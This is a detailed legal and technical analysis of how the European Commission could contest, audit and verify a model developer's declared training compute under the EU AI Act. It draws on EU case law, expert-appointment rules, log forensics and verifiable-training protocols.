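Zalando made two further arguments that a developer might be tempted to copy. It argued that the counting rules were too vague. On where users are located, the General Court replied that Zalando had interpreted the rule correctly in its own count. Zalando also argued that the number of users does not reflect how risky a platform is. The Court answered that assessing each platform's nature and risks would make designation long and costly. A challenge to the FLOP threshold as too crude would probably fail for the same reason. The AI Act is also easier to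 defend because it lets providers show that a particular model lacks the capabilities in question.

The judgment may be overturned. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (C-724/25 P), and Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* lists the case as under appeal. According to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026), Zalando complains, among other things, that the General Court reversed the burden of proof and wrongly presumed exposure. If the Court of Justice agrees with either complaint, the Commission will lose its best precedent for counting unexplained compute.

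### Telegram's reported users

Telegram resembles the developer in the example more than Zalando does, because outsiders doubted the figure itself. In early 2024 Telegram said it had about 41 million EU users, some 9% below the threshold of 45 million. Later that year it gave no number and said only that the parts of its service that might count as an online platform had significantly fewer than 45 million. In August 2024 the press reported that the Commission's technical experts were checking the figures, and a spokesman said the Commission could designate a platform based on its own calculations.

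The Commission had not designated Telegram by the end of that year, so the episode produced no legal ruling. It illustrates how long a self-reported figure just below a threshold can stand while an authority doubts it. It also suggests that the outcome can depend on which parts of a service count, just as a compute dispute might depend on whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. The Commission would find a compute figure harder to check, because outside companies can estimate an app's audience from panels and network traffic but have no comparable way to sample a private cluster's past activity.

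### When the Commission uses its own method

If the Commission rejects the developer's compute figure, it needs one of its own. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (T-55/24) and *TikTok Technology* (T-58/24), both decided on 10 September 2025, the General Court considered when the Commission may substitute its own figures for a company's.

Very large platforms pay an annual fee for their supervision, in proportion to their user numbers. To set the fees for 2023, the Commission used data from two market-research companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, instead of the platforms' own counts. TikTok objected that the Commission should have started from the reported figures and asked for more information if it found them incomplete.

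The General Court of the European Union rejected that argument in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The Commission could use reported data, information it had requested or "any other information available", and the rules did not rank these sources. The Commission also had good reason to doubt that the platforms had all counted in the same way, especially as it lacked some of their data.

TikTok still won, because the Commission had attached its counting method to each fee decision when the Digital Services Act required it to adopt the method in a delegated act. The Commission must consult national experts on this type of secondary legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council can object to it. The Court rejected the Commission's arguments that a detailed method would need constant updating and could expose business secrets. It annulled the decisions but kept their effects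 for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission would not have to repay the fees at once. There seems to be no appeal judgment in either case.

A developer could use this against the Commission's guidelines on compute. Article 53(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts on how providers should measure and calculate what they document, including training compute. The Commission does not seem to have adopted one. The detailed counting rules are in non-binding guidelines, and a decision that simply applied them would somewhat resemble the fee decisions.

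The Commission has a fairly good answer to this argument. The Digital Services Act obliged it to set out the detailed method for the fee in a delegated act, whereas Article 53(5) of the AI Act only allows it to adopt one. The AI Act also contains the threshold, and recital 111 lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count. The argument is more promising on points that appear only in the guidelines, such as the rule that discarded samples count. The guidelines' exclusions are also absent from the Act, but they favour developers, who have little reason to challenge them. The Commission could reduce the risk by explaining in its decision why the disputed jobs count under the Act, without relying on the guidelines.

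The General Court also held that "average monthly active recipients" must mean the same thing throughout the Digital Services Act. That reasoning might be used to challenge the Commission's approach of defining training compute narrowly for ordinary models and broadly for the systemic-risk test. But the AI Act's own wording differs, since Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, while the list of required documentation refers to the computational resources used for training.

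The fee cases are weakest as a guide to accuracy. A fee depends on each platform's share of the total, so an error that inflates every platform's number equally leaves the fees unchanged. The same error would push some models over a compute threshold, because the threshold is absolute. Tar and Newman (2025) pointed out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the judgments also left open whether it was fair to rely on third-party data.

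### Arguing that a model above the threshold is not advanced enough

Once the total is above 10^25 FLOP, the burden moves to the provider, which has to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. The most direct way is to show that the model does not match the most advanced models. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details of the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe.

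The FLOP figure is also evidence of capability here. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and it does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. Both points help the developer in the worked example, whose model would be only 3% above a threshold that legislators adopted in 2024. Leading models have improved a great deal since then, and a model trained with so little compute would probably struggle to match them. The developer might do better to accept the FLOP count and argue about the model's capabilities instead.

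A provider that concedes the figure, however, remains subject to the systemic-risk duties until the day the Commission informs it that its arguments have been accepted. Acceptance does not remove the duties for the earlier period. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its acceptance if it relied on substantially incorrect information. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission gives the provider a draft of the decision and a chance to respond.

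The arguments also have to accompany a notification, so a developer that never notified may have lost the chance to make them. Under Article 52(5), providers can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, but the guidelines describe this only for designations based on the other criteria. A developer whose total is close to 10^25 therefore has some reason to notify as a precaution. The Act doesn't seem to forbid this, although Article 52 is written for providers that accept that they meet the requirement.

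The Court of Justice may soon clarify how strong such arguments have to be. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies, presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets certain thresholds. These include a market value of €75 billion (or a high EU turnover) and a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accepted that it met them but argued that it was not a gatekeeper, partly because most of its market value came from China. In *Bytedance* (T-1077/23, 2024), the General Court found the company's arguments too weak to "manifestly" call the presumption into question, according to Lawyers Week's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance*.

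ByteDance appealed (C-627/24 P). At the hearing in May 2026, it argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it, as Crofts (2026) reported in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*. Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court, issued an opinion on 15 October. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would require a "high degree of plausibility", which is more than doubt but less than near-certainty. Biondi recommended dismissing the appeal, but the Court had asked for an opinion on only part of the case, and such opinions do not bind it.

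The AI Act borrows much of its language from the Digital Markets Act, including "sufficiently substantiated" and "exceptionally", but not the word "manifestly", which the Commission added in its guidelines. Under the Digital Markets Act, arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question can lead to a market investigation, in which the Commission looks at the company more thoroughly. The AI Act has no such second stage, so the Commission would be using a preliminary test as its final one. A developer could fairly object that the AI Act itself requires less.

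*Bytedance* gives no guidance on a disputed count, because the company accepted its own numbers. Courts can also overturn gatekeeper designations. De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* reports that in June 2026 the General Court upheld Meta's designation for Facebook and Messenger but annulled it for Marketplace (T-1078/23).

### Designation without an exact figure

The Commission may be able to avoid the argument about FLOP altogether. Article 52(4) lets it designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

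- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, which the Commission may infer from estimated cost, training time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
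- the number of registered end users

Several of these are much easier to establish than the purpose of an old cluster job. The Commission can test a released model itself, and it can request the number of business customers with a single question. In the worked example, both sides already agree on the 100 billion parameters and the 13.5 trillion tokens. The compute would still be relevant, but whether the total was 8.1×10^24 or 1.03×10^25 FLOP would hardly matter.

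Under this route, the Commission has to prove that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, instead of proving the compute count, and it can't rely on the presumption that applies above the threshold. For a middling model that only just crossed 10^25 FLOP, that may be harder than proving the count. Designation works best for a very capable model whose developer reports surprisingly little compute.

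Designation on other criteria also applies only to the future. A provider designated under Article 52(4) takes on its duties when the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas a provider that crossed the threshold took them on the day it did so. Designation therefore does not settle whether the developer should have notified the Commission earlier, neglected its safety duties in the meantime or declared a wrong figure. To fine the developer for any of this, the Commission still has to examine the logs.

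### Proving an infringement

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider for infringing the relevant rules or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it must first find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently".

Article 101 of the AI Act does not allocate the burden of proof, but the EU courts would almost certainly place it on the Commission. The Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence, and the Court of Justice applied that principle to competition fines in *Hüls* (C-199/92 P, 1999). AI fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is severe enough to call for the same protection. Providers that do not follow the Code of Practice are supposed to demonstrate their compliance by other means. This may justify many questions from the AI Office, but it would be a large step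 to conclude that these providers have to prove their innocence.

In competition cases, the Commission needs evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place, and any remaining doubt benefits the company. In the worked example, training accounts for 8.1×10^24 FLOP, so the Commission would have to show that at least another 1.9×10^24 counts, which is about 86% of the unexplained remainder. It could also lose on the utilisation figure alone if the developer's engineers can give good reasons for using 37% instead of 38%. At 37%, the log total would be 1.26×10^25 FLOP, and subtracting the 2.7×10^24 of recomputed activations would leave 9.9×10^24, just below the threshold.

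The Commission does not have to prove every detail separately. In competition cases the courts look at the evidence as a whole, and the Commission may fill gaps by inference. The limits of this approach are in dispute in a case about Google's AdSense contracts with publishers, in which the General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine. In November 2026 Advocate General Kokott advised the Court of Justice that the General Court was wrong to demand a check of each contract, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine*. If the Court of Justice agrees, the Commission will have a better argument for treating a few thousand similar data-generation jobs as a group. The analogy is loose, because the Google case concerns the effect of contracts on competition, whereas a FLOP total is a sum, and wrongly including one group of jobs can change the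 result.

The Commission bears the legal burden of proof throughout, but the company may still have to answer the Commission's evidence. In *Aalborg Portland* (C-204/00 P, 2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice said that one side's evidence can be strong enough to require an explanation from the other. If the other side gives none, the court may treat the point as proved.

How good the explanation must be depends on the type of evidence, as *E.ON Energie* (C-89/11 P, 2012) illustrates. During an inspection, Commission officials sealed a door at the energy company's offices. The next morning the word "VOID" was visible on the seal, a sign that someone had removed it. The company suggested that the seal was past its shelf life and that a cleaning product might have affected it, but the Court upheld the €38 million fine. When the Commission infers an infringement only because it sees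 no other explanation for the facts, the company just needs to offer a plausible alternative. But when the Commission has evidence that would normally prove the infringement, the company has to prove that a fault existed and that it undermines the evidence, not just mention a possible one.

The gap between the log total and the declaration is the weaker kind of evidence. The developer can attribute the gap to failed experiments, and if that explanation is plausible and nothing contradicts it, the Commission should lose the fining case. A catalogue entry that links the disputed jobs to a dataset, and the dataset to the released model, is more like the broken seal. The developer would then have to show that this entry was wrong, and suggesting that catalogues sometimes contain errors would not be enough. An engineer's statement that someone had renamed the jobs falls between the two, and the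 Commission would want documents to support it.

### Fault and the 30% margin

Suppose the Commission has proved a true total of 1.03×10^25 FLOP. The declared 8.1×10^24 is within the 30% margin, but the developer still had to notify the Commission of the model. If the countable operations were spread evenly over the 50 days, the total passed 10^25 on the 49th day, and the developer had at most two weeks from then to notify. The Commission can fine it for missing the deadline mainly if the developer was at fault.

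EU courts interpret intent and negligence broadly. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), the Court of Justice held that a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition, even if its lawyers advised that the conduct was legal. A developer therefore cannot rely on a legal opinion that its synthetic data didn't count toward training compute.

The Commission's own guidance carries more weight. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005) the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of practice, and may breach legitimate expectations or equal treatment if it departs from them. A developer that followed the guidelines could fairly object to a fine for the resulting error. But the guidelines call for an estimate accurate within 30% "in the providers' best judgement", so the reason for the error matters as much as its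 size.

If the developer counted every relevant job but underestimated the utilisation of its chips, it made the kind of mistake the margin is meant to cover. The Commission could still require the developer to meet the systemic-risk duties, but would find it hard to show that the developer was negligent before it learned the true total.

A developer is in a weaker position if its figure is within 30% only by luck. This applies to a developer that used the parameter formula and forgot about data generation, which a careful reader would have counted because the guidelines expressly include non-public synthetic data. It also applies to a developer whose estimate was right before training began but which generated the data later and never updated the figure. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor their compute closely throughout the model's life.

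The margin may even count against a developer near the threshold, because adding 30% to an estimate of 7.7×10^24 FLOP or more brings it to at least 10^25. Providers must notify when they can foresee that a model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, so a developer that declares 8.1×10^24 has good reason to check its logs before deciding it has nothing to report. No court has held that it must check, but failure to do so would be useful evidence of negligence.

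The margin is no defence if someone renamed the jobs to keep the total down. The Commission would not have to show that senior managers knew. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), a case about data-protection fines, the Court of Justice held that a company can be at fault even if its management neither acted nor knew. The same reasoning would probably cover an engineer or team leader who renamed the jobs as part of their work.

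The Commission may find it easiest to bring a case about the developer's answers. If the developer answered a request for its cumulative training compute with a figure of 8.1×10^24 FLOP and did not mention that it had left out data generation, the answer was at least incomplete. The Commission would have to prove the omission and that the developer was at fault for it, but not that the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It would be much harder to fine a developer that gave the same number but also explained its method and listed what it had excluded.

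## How independent experts are chosen and how they test the figure

A dispute over training compute needs someone who can read the records of an 8,000-chip cluster and tell whether a job trained a model, produced data for it or yielded nothing useful. The AI Office can give this work to its own staff. Article 92(2) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. These experts must have up-to-date expertise, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work accurately and objectively.

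### Routes to an appointment

Under Article 4 of the European Commission's procedural regulation, the Commission normally publishes a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria and appoints experts from the applicants. It may keep a standing list of applicants and appoint from it later without a new procedure. It can also hire evaluators through public procurement, which would suit work that needs a whole firm, such as a forensic review of several months of logs.

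The quickest route is to appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The panel's 60 members began two-year terms in June 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists compute measurement among their fields. Most of them work in academia. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote a 2022 study of trends in the compute used to train AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, requires at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of EU or European Economic Area countries and allows no more than three from any one of these countries.

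Estimating compute and auditing a cluster require different skills. A researcher who calculates a model's compute from its parameter count and number of training tokens may never have worked with a job scheduler. The Commission has a legal reason to choose experts with the right skills. In *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), a customs case about an imported electron microscope, the Court of Justice declared a Commission decision invalid, partly because nothing showed that the experts it relied on had the scientific knowledge the case required.

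### Ties to developers

Article 3 of the procedural regulation requires the Commission to consider several factors when it assesses an expert's independence, including shared owners, managers, staff or resources; earlier appointments as a Commission evaluator; and contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must also declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including the interests of close family members.

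These checks matter for panel members too, because the panel's own rules bar members from jobs and contracts with providers only during their term. A researcher could leave a developer in May and join the panel in June. The look-back would alert the Commission to that job before it made the researcher an evaluator. Even then, the Commission would weigh a recent contract as a factor rather than automatically exclude the person.

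EU agencies in older fields are stricter. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare their interests from the past five. Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, wanted the Commission to phase in similar restrictions because so few people are qualified. Experts could have come straight from developers until August 2028, after which the Commission would have excluded anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. Experts would also have had to wait 12 months before joining a developer. The final regulation contains neither rule.

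The shortage is probably worse for compute audits than for safety testing, since few people outside developers and cloud companies have run a cluster of this size. The ties listed in Article 3 are all to *providers* of AI systems or models, so an engineer from a cloud company that only rents out chips would have no listed tie, even if that company had supplied the cluster in dispute. The Commission would have to rely on the engineer's declaration of interest to learn of the connection.

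### Industry objections and the final text

CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, criticized the draft from the other side. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called for much stronger safeguards for the providers that experts would examine. The Commission accepted some of the criticism from both sides.

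| Objection to the March 2026 draft | Raised by | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts need not declare their interests | Uuk | Every appointed expert must make a declaration |
| Providers cannot formally object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
| The Commission cannot clearly revoke an appointment | Uuk | The Commission may end it in three situations |
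| One expert may evaluate several rivals | CCIA Europe | No ban, but earlier appointments are a factor |
| Panel members may both raise an alert and evaluate | CCIA Europe | Direct appointment from the panel remains |
| Experts need not delete data afterwards | CCIA Europe | No express duty to delete |

The look-back period also changed slightly. It was 12 months in the draft, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), and is "at least" 12 months in the final text.

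CCIA Europe objected that a panel expert who has helped raise an alarm about a model may want to be proved right. It also argued that the AI Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models. The second objection is weak, because Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to appoint evaluators from the panel. The first is more serious. To deal with conflicts between the two roles, the panel's rules require the Commission to check whether appointing a member as an evaluator could affect the member's current panel work and, if so, to give that work to someone else. But the member still carries out the evaluation, and the rule does not address an alert that the panel has already sent.

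The Commission could solve most of the problem by choosing someone who had opposed the alert or taken no part in it. An alert needs the support of at least 31 of the 60 members, which leaves up to 29 others. If nearly everyone supported it, the Commission could turn to its standing list.

An expert who examines a developer's job records learns how it divides its chips between training, synthetic data and failed ideas, and cannot forget this before examining a rival. EU law binds the experts to professional secrecy, and they must maintain security protocols, but neither rule stops what they have learned from influencing their advice. But an expert who has examined several clusters is more likely to count compute the same way for every developer. With so few specialists available, a strict ban on examining rival developers might also leave the Commission without a competent evaluator.

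A developer that distrusts an expert can now submit observations explaining why, such as the expert's past work for a competitor's litigation team. The Commission may end the appointment only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the Act's criteria, and even then it does not have to. The regulation sets no deadline for a reply and does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime. The removal clause also cites the wrong paragraph for the observations, an error that a court would probably disregard.

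### Whether the mandate covers past training

Article 92 provides for evaluations of a model, but a compute audit examines what the developer did months or years earlier. A developer could therefore argue that an expert appointed to evaluate its model has no authority to reconstruct its old job schedule.

However, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, one aim of an evaluation is "to assess compliance of the provider with obligations under this Regulation". A provider's duty to notify a model depends on the cumulative compute used to train it, which nobody can check from the finished model alone. An expert's mandate to assess compliance with that duty should therefore extend to the training records.

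The argument is weakest against an expert who only reads logs that the Commission has already obtained through a request for information. Naming the obligation in question in the appointment would also help.

The Commission could also avoid the argument by asking the scientific panel for advice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel's tasks include advising on which models carry systemic risk. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. If they need documents from the developer, a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise the rapporteur to request them, and the AI Office may refuse the request. The three experts, who have other jobs, could check the developer's method and arithmetic but would struggle to reconstruct 50 days of cluster activity.

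### The weight of an expert's report

The procedural regulation does not make an expert's conclusions binding. The Commission makes the decision and has to defend it. In *Dalmine* (C-407/04 P, 2007), a cartel case about steel tubes, the Court of Justice confirmed that EU courts assess evidence freely and judge it by its reliability. A compute report would therefore carry more weight if the expert had checked the logs against other records and set out the calculation so that another engineer could repeat it.

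The Commission can disagree with an expert's report, but it must explain why. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99, 2002), the EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed, going further than a scientific committee had advised. The court upheld the ban but ruled that an institution that departs from such an opinion must give reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. If the Commission's own expert put the total in the worked example at 9.9×10^24 FLOP, the Commission could hardly find 1.03×10^25 without explaining where the expert went wrong.

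### Checking that the logs are genuine

Before adding anything up, the expert needs to check whether anyone has changed the records, usually with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash. If the developer gave the hashes of its daily logs to an outsider during training, the expert can recalculate them from the logs and compare the two sets to detect any later edit.

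A digital signature proves who approved the file, provided the signing key is safe. The prototype *AIBoMGen* signs all its training records with one key that the platform manages, so an insider with that key could sign a false record.

A matching hash proves only that a record has not changed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning that first compares hashes to confirm that the stored data are intact. The system then repeats selected parts of the computation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, to confirm that the work was done honestly. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing training, describes protected hardware as important but incomplete, because attackers may still exploit the chip's design or the computer that hosts it.

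Most developers have probably not lodged hashes of their logs with anyone, so the expert must compare records that different people kept for different reasons, such as the scheduler's database, its backups, cloud invoices, electricity bills and the dates of saved model versions. In the worked example, 8,000 chips running for 50 days make 9.6 million chip-hours. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips alone should have used no more than about 6.7 million kilowatt-hours. Some machines may be missing from the log if the site used far more electricity than the logged chips, cooling and other equipment would need.

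None of this catches a job that had a false name from the start. To find one, the expert should ignore the name and check which program the job ran, which files it read and where it wrote its output. If a job labelled "failed experiment" loaded a finished model, generated text for a week and saved it in the training-data directory, the developer should have to explain why.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

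Genuine logs can still be incomplete. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a method in which a data-centre operator keeps a register of what its chips did and lets a verifier check the entries. The operator can leave some entries unproven if it shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

In the example, one H100 at 38% utilisation performs about 1.35×10^18 FLOP per hour. The undisputed training passes fall 1.9×10^24 FLOP short of the 10^25 threshold, a gap that would take about 1.4 million chip-hours to close. The disputed jobs used about 1.6 million. If the developer can show that a little over 200,000 of those hours went into failed experiments, the rest cannot bring the model to the threshold, and nobody needs to identify the other jobs.

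This calculation assumes that every job ran at the average utilisation. Generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, so the expert should measure the two kinds of work separately if the logs allow. If the 38% average is right but the disputed jobs ran well below it, the training jobs must have run above it, and the disputed jobs would account for a smaller share of the operations than of the chip-hours.

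Compute accounting also works only for chips that the verifier knows about. At the same utilisation, a second cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform the missing 1.9×10^24 FLOP in about two months. Scher and Thiergart recommend counting chips on site and tracking them from the factory, because secret data centres are hard to find and developers can spread training over several small ones. An EU expert cannot do this without the developer's consent, since Article 92 gives no right to enter a data centre. The expert can compare the list of clusters with the developer's accounts, which should show what it paid for chips, cloud services and electricity. If the developer had used a partner's cluster for free, the accounts might not show it.

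Better hardware could narrow this gap. According to Ansari, the tamper-proof enclosures that Petrie and colleagues propose could prevent operations from being counted twice and could support proof that certain operations did not take place. Such proof would still cover only the chips inside the enclosures.

### Linking jobs to models

Once the expert has a complete list of jobs, they trace where the output went. A catalogue like the one at Thomson Reuters would show this directly. Without one, the expert can compare hashes of the generated files with hashes of the files that the training program read. The developer's claim that the synthetic data went to a smaller sister model would fail if the same files appeared in the larger model's training run.

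If those files are gone, the model itself may hold some evidence. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) discusses Proof-of-Training-Data, in which a verifier takes versions of the model saved during training and tests whether each one has memorised the data it had just seen. The technique needs those saved versions, and Arun and colleagues consider it too narrow and insecure for valuable work. In a compute dispute, it would be better as support for other evidence than as sole proof of a link.

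*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a more exact method for future runs. The developer provides quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour, and a verifier occasionally challenges the developer to replay part of the training. With this method, the verifier can determine whether a given piece of data was used. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, some of them trained across several chips, and report minimal overhead. The example model is 50 times larger than the largest of these, and its developer would have had to adopt the method before training began.

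### Repeating part of the run

An expert can also repeat part of the training. The developer supplies a saved version of the model, the code and the data used in the next training steps. The expert runs those steps and compares the result with the developer's next saved version. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, because the expert needs the code, which is among the developer's most sensitive property.

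Repeating 0.1% of the log total would mean performing 1.3×10^22 FLOP. On 64 H100s at 40% utilisation, this takes

1.3×10^22 ÷ (64 × 989 trillion × 0.40) ≈ 513,000 seconds,

or about six days. The model should fit, since the weights and training state of a 100-billion-parameter model take up roughly 1.6 terabytes and the 64 chips have about 5 terabytes of memory between them. The Commission could afford a test of this size.

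The expert should choose which parts of the log to check at random, after the developer has handed over the complete log. The disputed jobs account for about 17% of the compute. If the developer had misdescribed all of them, 20 random checks weighted by compute would include at least one of these jobs more than 97% of the time. If 1% of the log were false, the same checks would include a false entry 18% of the time.

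In the example, the main benefit of repeating a few training steps would be a better measurement. The expert can count the operations in each step and see whether the program recomputes its activations. Multiplying the count by the number of steps gives a total for the training jobs that does not depend on average utilisation, which could end the argument over 37% or 38%. The expert can do the same with samples of the disputed jobs.

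An expert who repeats a job learns how many operations it took but much less about its purpose. If the developer labelled data generation as a failed experiment, the program will generate the same kind of text the second time, and the expert won't learn whether the developer threw the original text away.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

The developer may not accept the result of the expert's repeat of the training run. If the two end up with different models, someone has to establish who made the mistake without repeating the whole run a third time. Computer scientists have developed protocols for this, mainly for customers who pay another company to train a model.

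*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a procedure involving a trainer, an auditor and a judge with little computing power. The auditor repeats the whole training run. Both sides save a hash of the model at regular intervals and combine the hashes in a tree whose top value changes if any hash changes. If the top values match, the audit ends. If they differ, the two sides compare their hashes at the halfway point. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The two sides keep halving the interval until they reach the first disputed step, which the judge can check.

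For a run of about a million steps with a hash for each, this takes about 20 rounds, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

Arun and colleagues' protocol, Verde, needs fewer rounds because each side sends many hashes at a time. With 100 hashes per round, three rounds are enough for a million steps. The trainers do not have to save every step during the original run, because they can repeat the disputed interval and save more points within it. If they save 20 points each time, they repeat less than 6% of the run in total. Verde then searches the disputed step for the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on which the trainers disagree. The referee recalculates only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

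Both protocols require honest parties to get exactly the same numbers, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Over a long run, these differences grow until the parties' models no longer match. Srivastava and colleagues solve the problem by calculating at higher precision, rounding the result, and recording which way it was rounded wherever two chips might round differently. Verde fixes the order of the additions. Both methods slow down the computation.

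| Test | Parameters | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues: training ResNet-50, an image model | 23 million | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Srivastava and colleagues: fine-tuning GPT-2 | 117 million | Same ranges |
| Arun and colleagues: training DistilBERT | 66 million | 258–312% |
| Arun and colleagues: training Llama-1B | 1 billion | 67–374%, depending on the chip |
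| Arun and colleagues: fine-tuning Llama-8B | 8 billion | 126% |

The slowdown is tolerable, especially compared with cryptographic proofs, which Arun and colleagues estimate require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original. Scale is the bigger obstacle. Verde's exact arithmetic works on only one chip at a time and only in 32-bit precision, while the example used 8,000 chips and 16-bit arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues also leave distributed training to future work. Their rounding records for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, which would be 20 terabytes over a million steps.

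*OVIG* compares gradients, the values that determine how each parameter changes, and accepts small differences within a limit set by experiment. This should suit ordinary hardware better than requiring identical numbers, though any tolerance leaves some room for careful cheating.

The protocols also make assumptions about the parties that a compute dispute doesn't meet. Verde identifies the right result only if at least one trainer is honest, and Srivastava and colleagues' protocol needs at least one honest auditor. Both also assume that someone has repeated the entire job, which for the training passes and recomputation in the example would occupy another 8,000 H100s for about six weeks. The AI Office is unlikely to pay for this to resolve a gap of 2.2×10^24 FLOP.

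Even a perfect match would not resolve the dispute over the gap. The protocols take the training data as given and test whether the declared training produces the declared model, so a referee cannot detect extra work that leaves the final model unchanged. For example, the training run would look the same whether the developer spent 2.2×10^24 FLOP generating the data or downloaded them.

The halving method could be more useful on the records themselves. A cloud company and a developer could each calculate running totals of chip-hours and compare them at the midpoint, then at the quarter, and so on until they found the first hour on which they disagreed. An expert who has both files can compare them line by line, but halving would help if the cloud company refused to hand over its full records and agreed to answer 20 narrow questions instead.

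### Sorting the jobs into legal categories

After these tests, the expert may establish that a job generated 40 billion tokens, and that the developer trained on a tenth of them and used the rest to adjust the next batch. Whether the whole job counts toward training compute depends on how one reads the AI Act and the Commission's guidelines, which an engineer has no special authority to interpret.

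A good report would therefore give separate figures rather than a single total. It could group the jobs by what they did and state the FLOP for each group, with a margin of error, so the Commission can add up the groups it considers countable. In the example, the figures might be 8.1×10^24 FLOP for training passes, 2.7×10^24 for recomputation, 1.5×10^24 for data that the developer used and 0.7×10^24 for jobs whose output nobody can trace. If the Commission excluded recomputation, the model would be below the threshold at 9.6×10^24 FLOP without the untraceable jobs, and above it at 1.03×10^25 with them.

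## Confidential evidence and the developer's right to see it

A report that sorts 50 days of cluster jobs by purpose also describes how the developer builds its models. The Commission must keep such material from the developer's rivals, but if it brings a case, it must also show the developer enough of the evidence to respond to the allegations. These duties conflict most when the evidence comes from another company, such as a cloud operator.

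### What compute records reveal

Maienza, in *Trade secrets in the AI era*, observes that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how the developer trained it, not in its source code. Compute records describe that training fairly directly. A rival who learned that the training passes took 8.1×10^24 FLOP, and who guessed that the model had 100 billion parameters, could work out the amount of training data:

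8.1×10^24 ÷ (6 × 100 billion) = 13.5 trillion tokens.

The logs also show the size of the cluster and how much of it generated synthetic data. Job names can reveal unannounced projects, and a list of failed experiments could save a competitor from repeating them.

In a shared data centre, one customer's records may contain information about another's work. For example, a machine's history shows who used it before and after that customer. The cloud company has its own secrets, such as its network layout and prices. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out chips and develop models, so a developer's supplier may also be its rival.

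### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must keep the data secure and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 Omnibus left these rules unchanged.

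The procedural regulation extends the rules on security and deletion to the Commission's independent experts. The Commission should not delete logs while a case or appeal is pending. In *Solvay* (C-109/10 P, 2011), the Court of Justice annulled a competition decision because the Commission had lost part of the file and the company could no longer check the missing documents for evidence in its favour.

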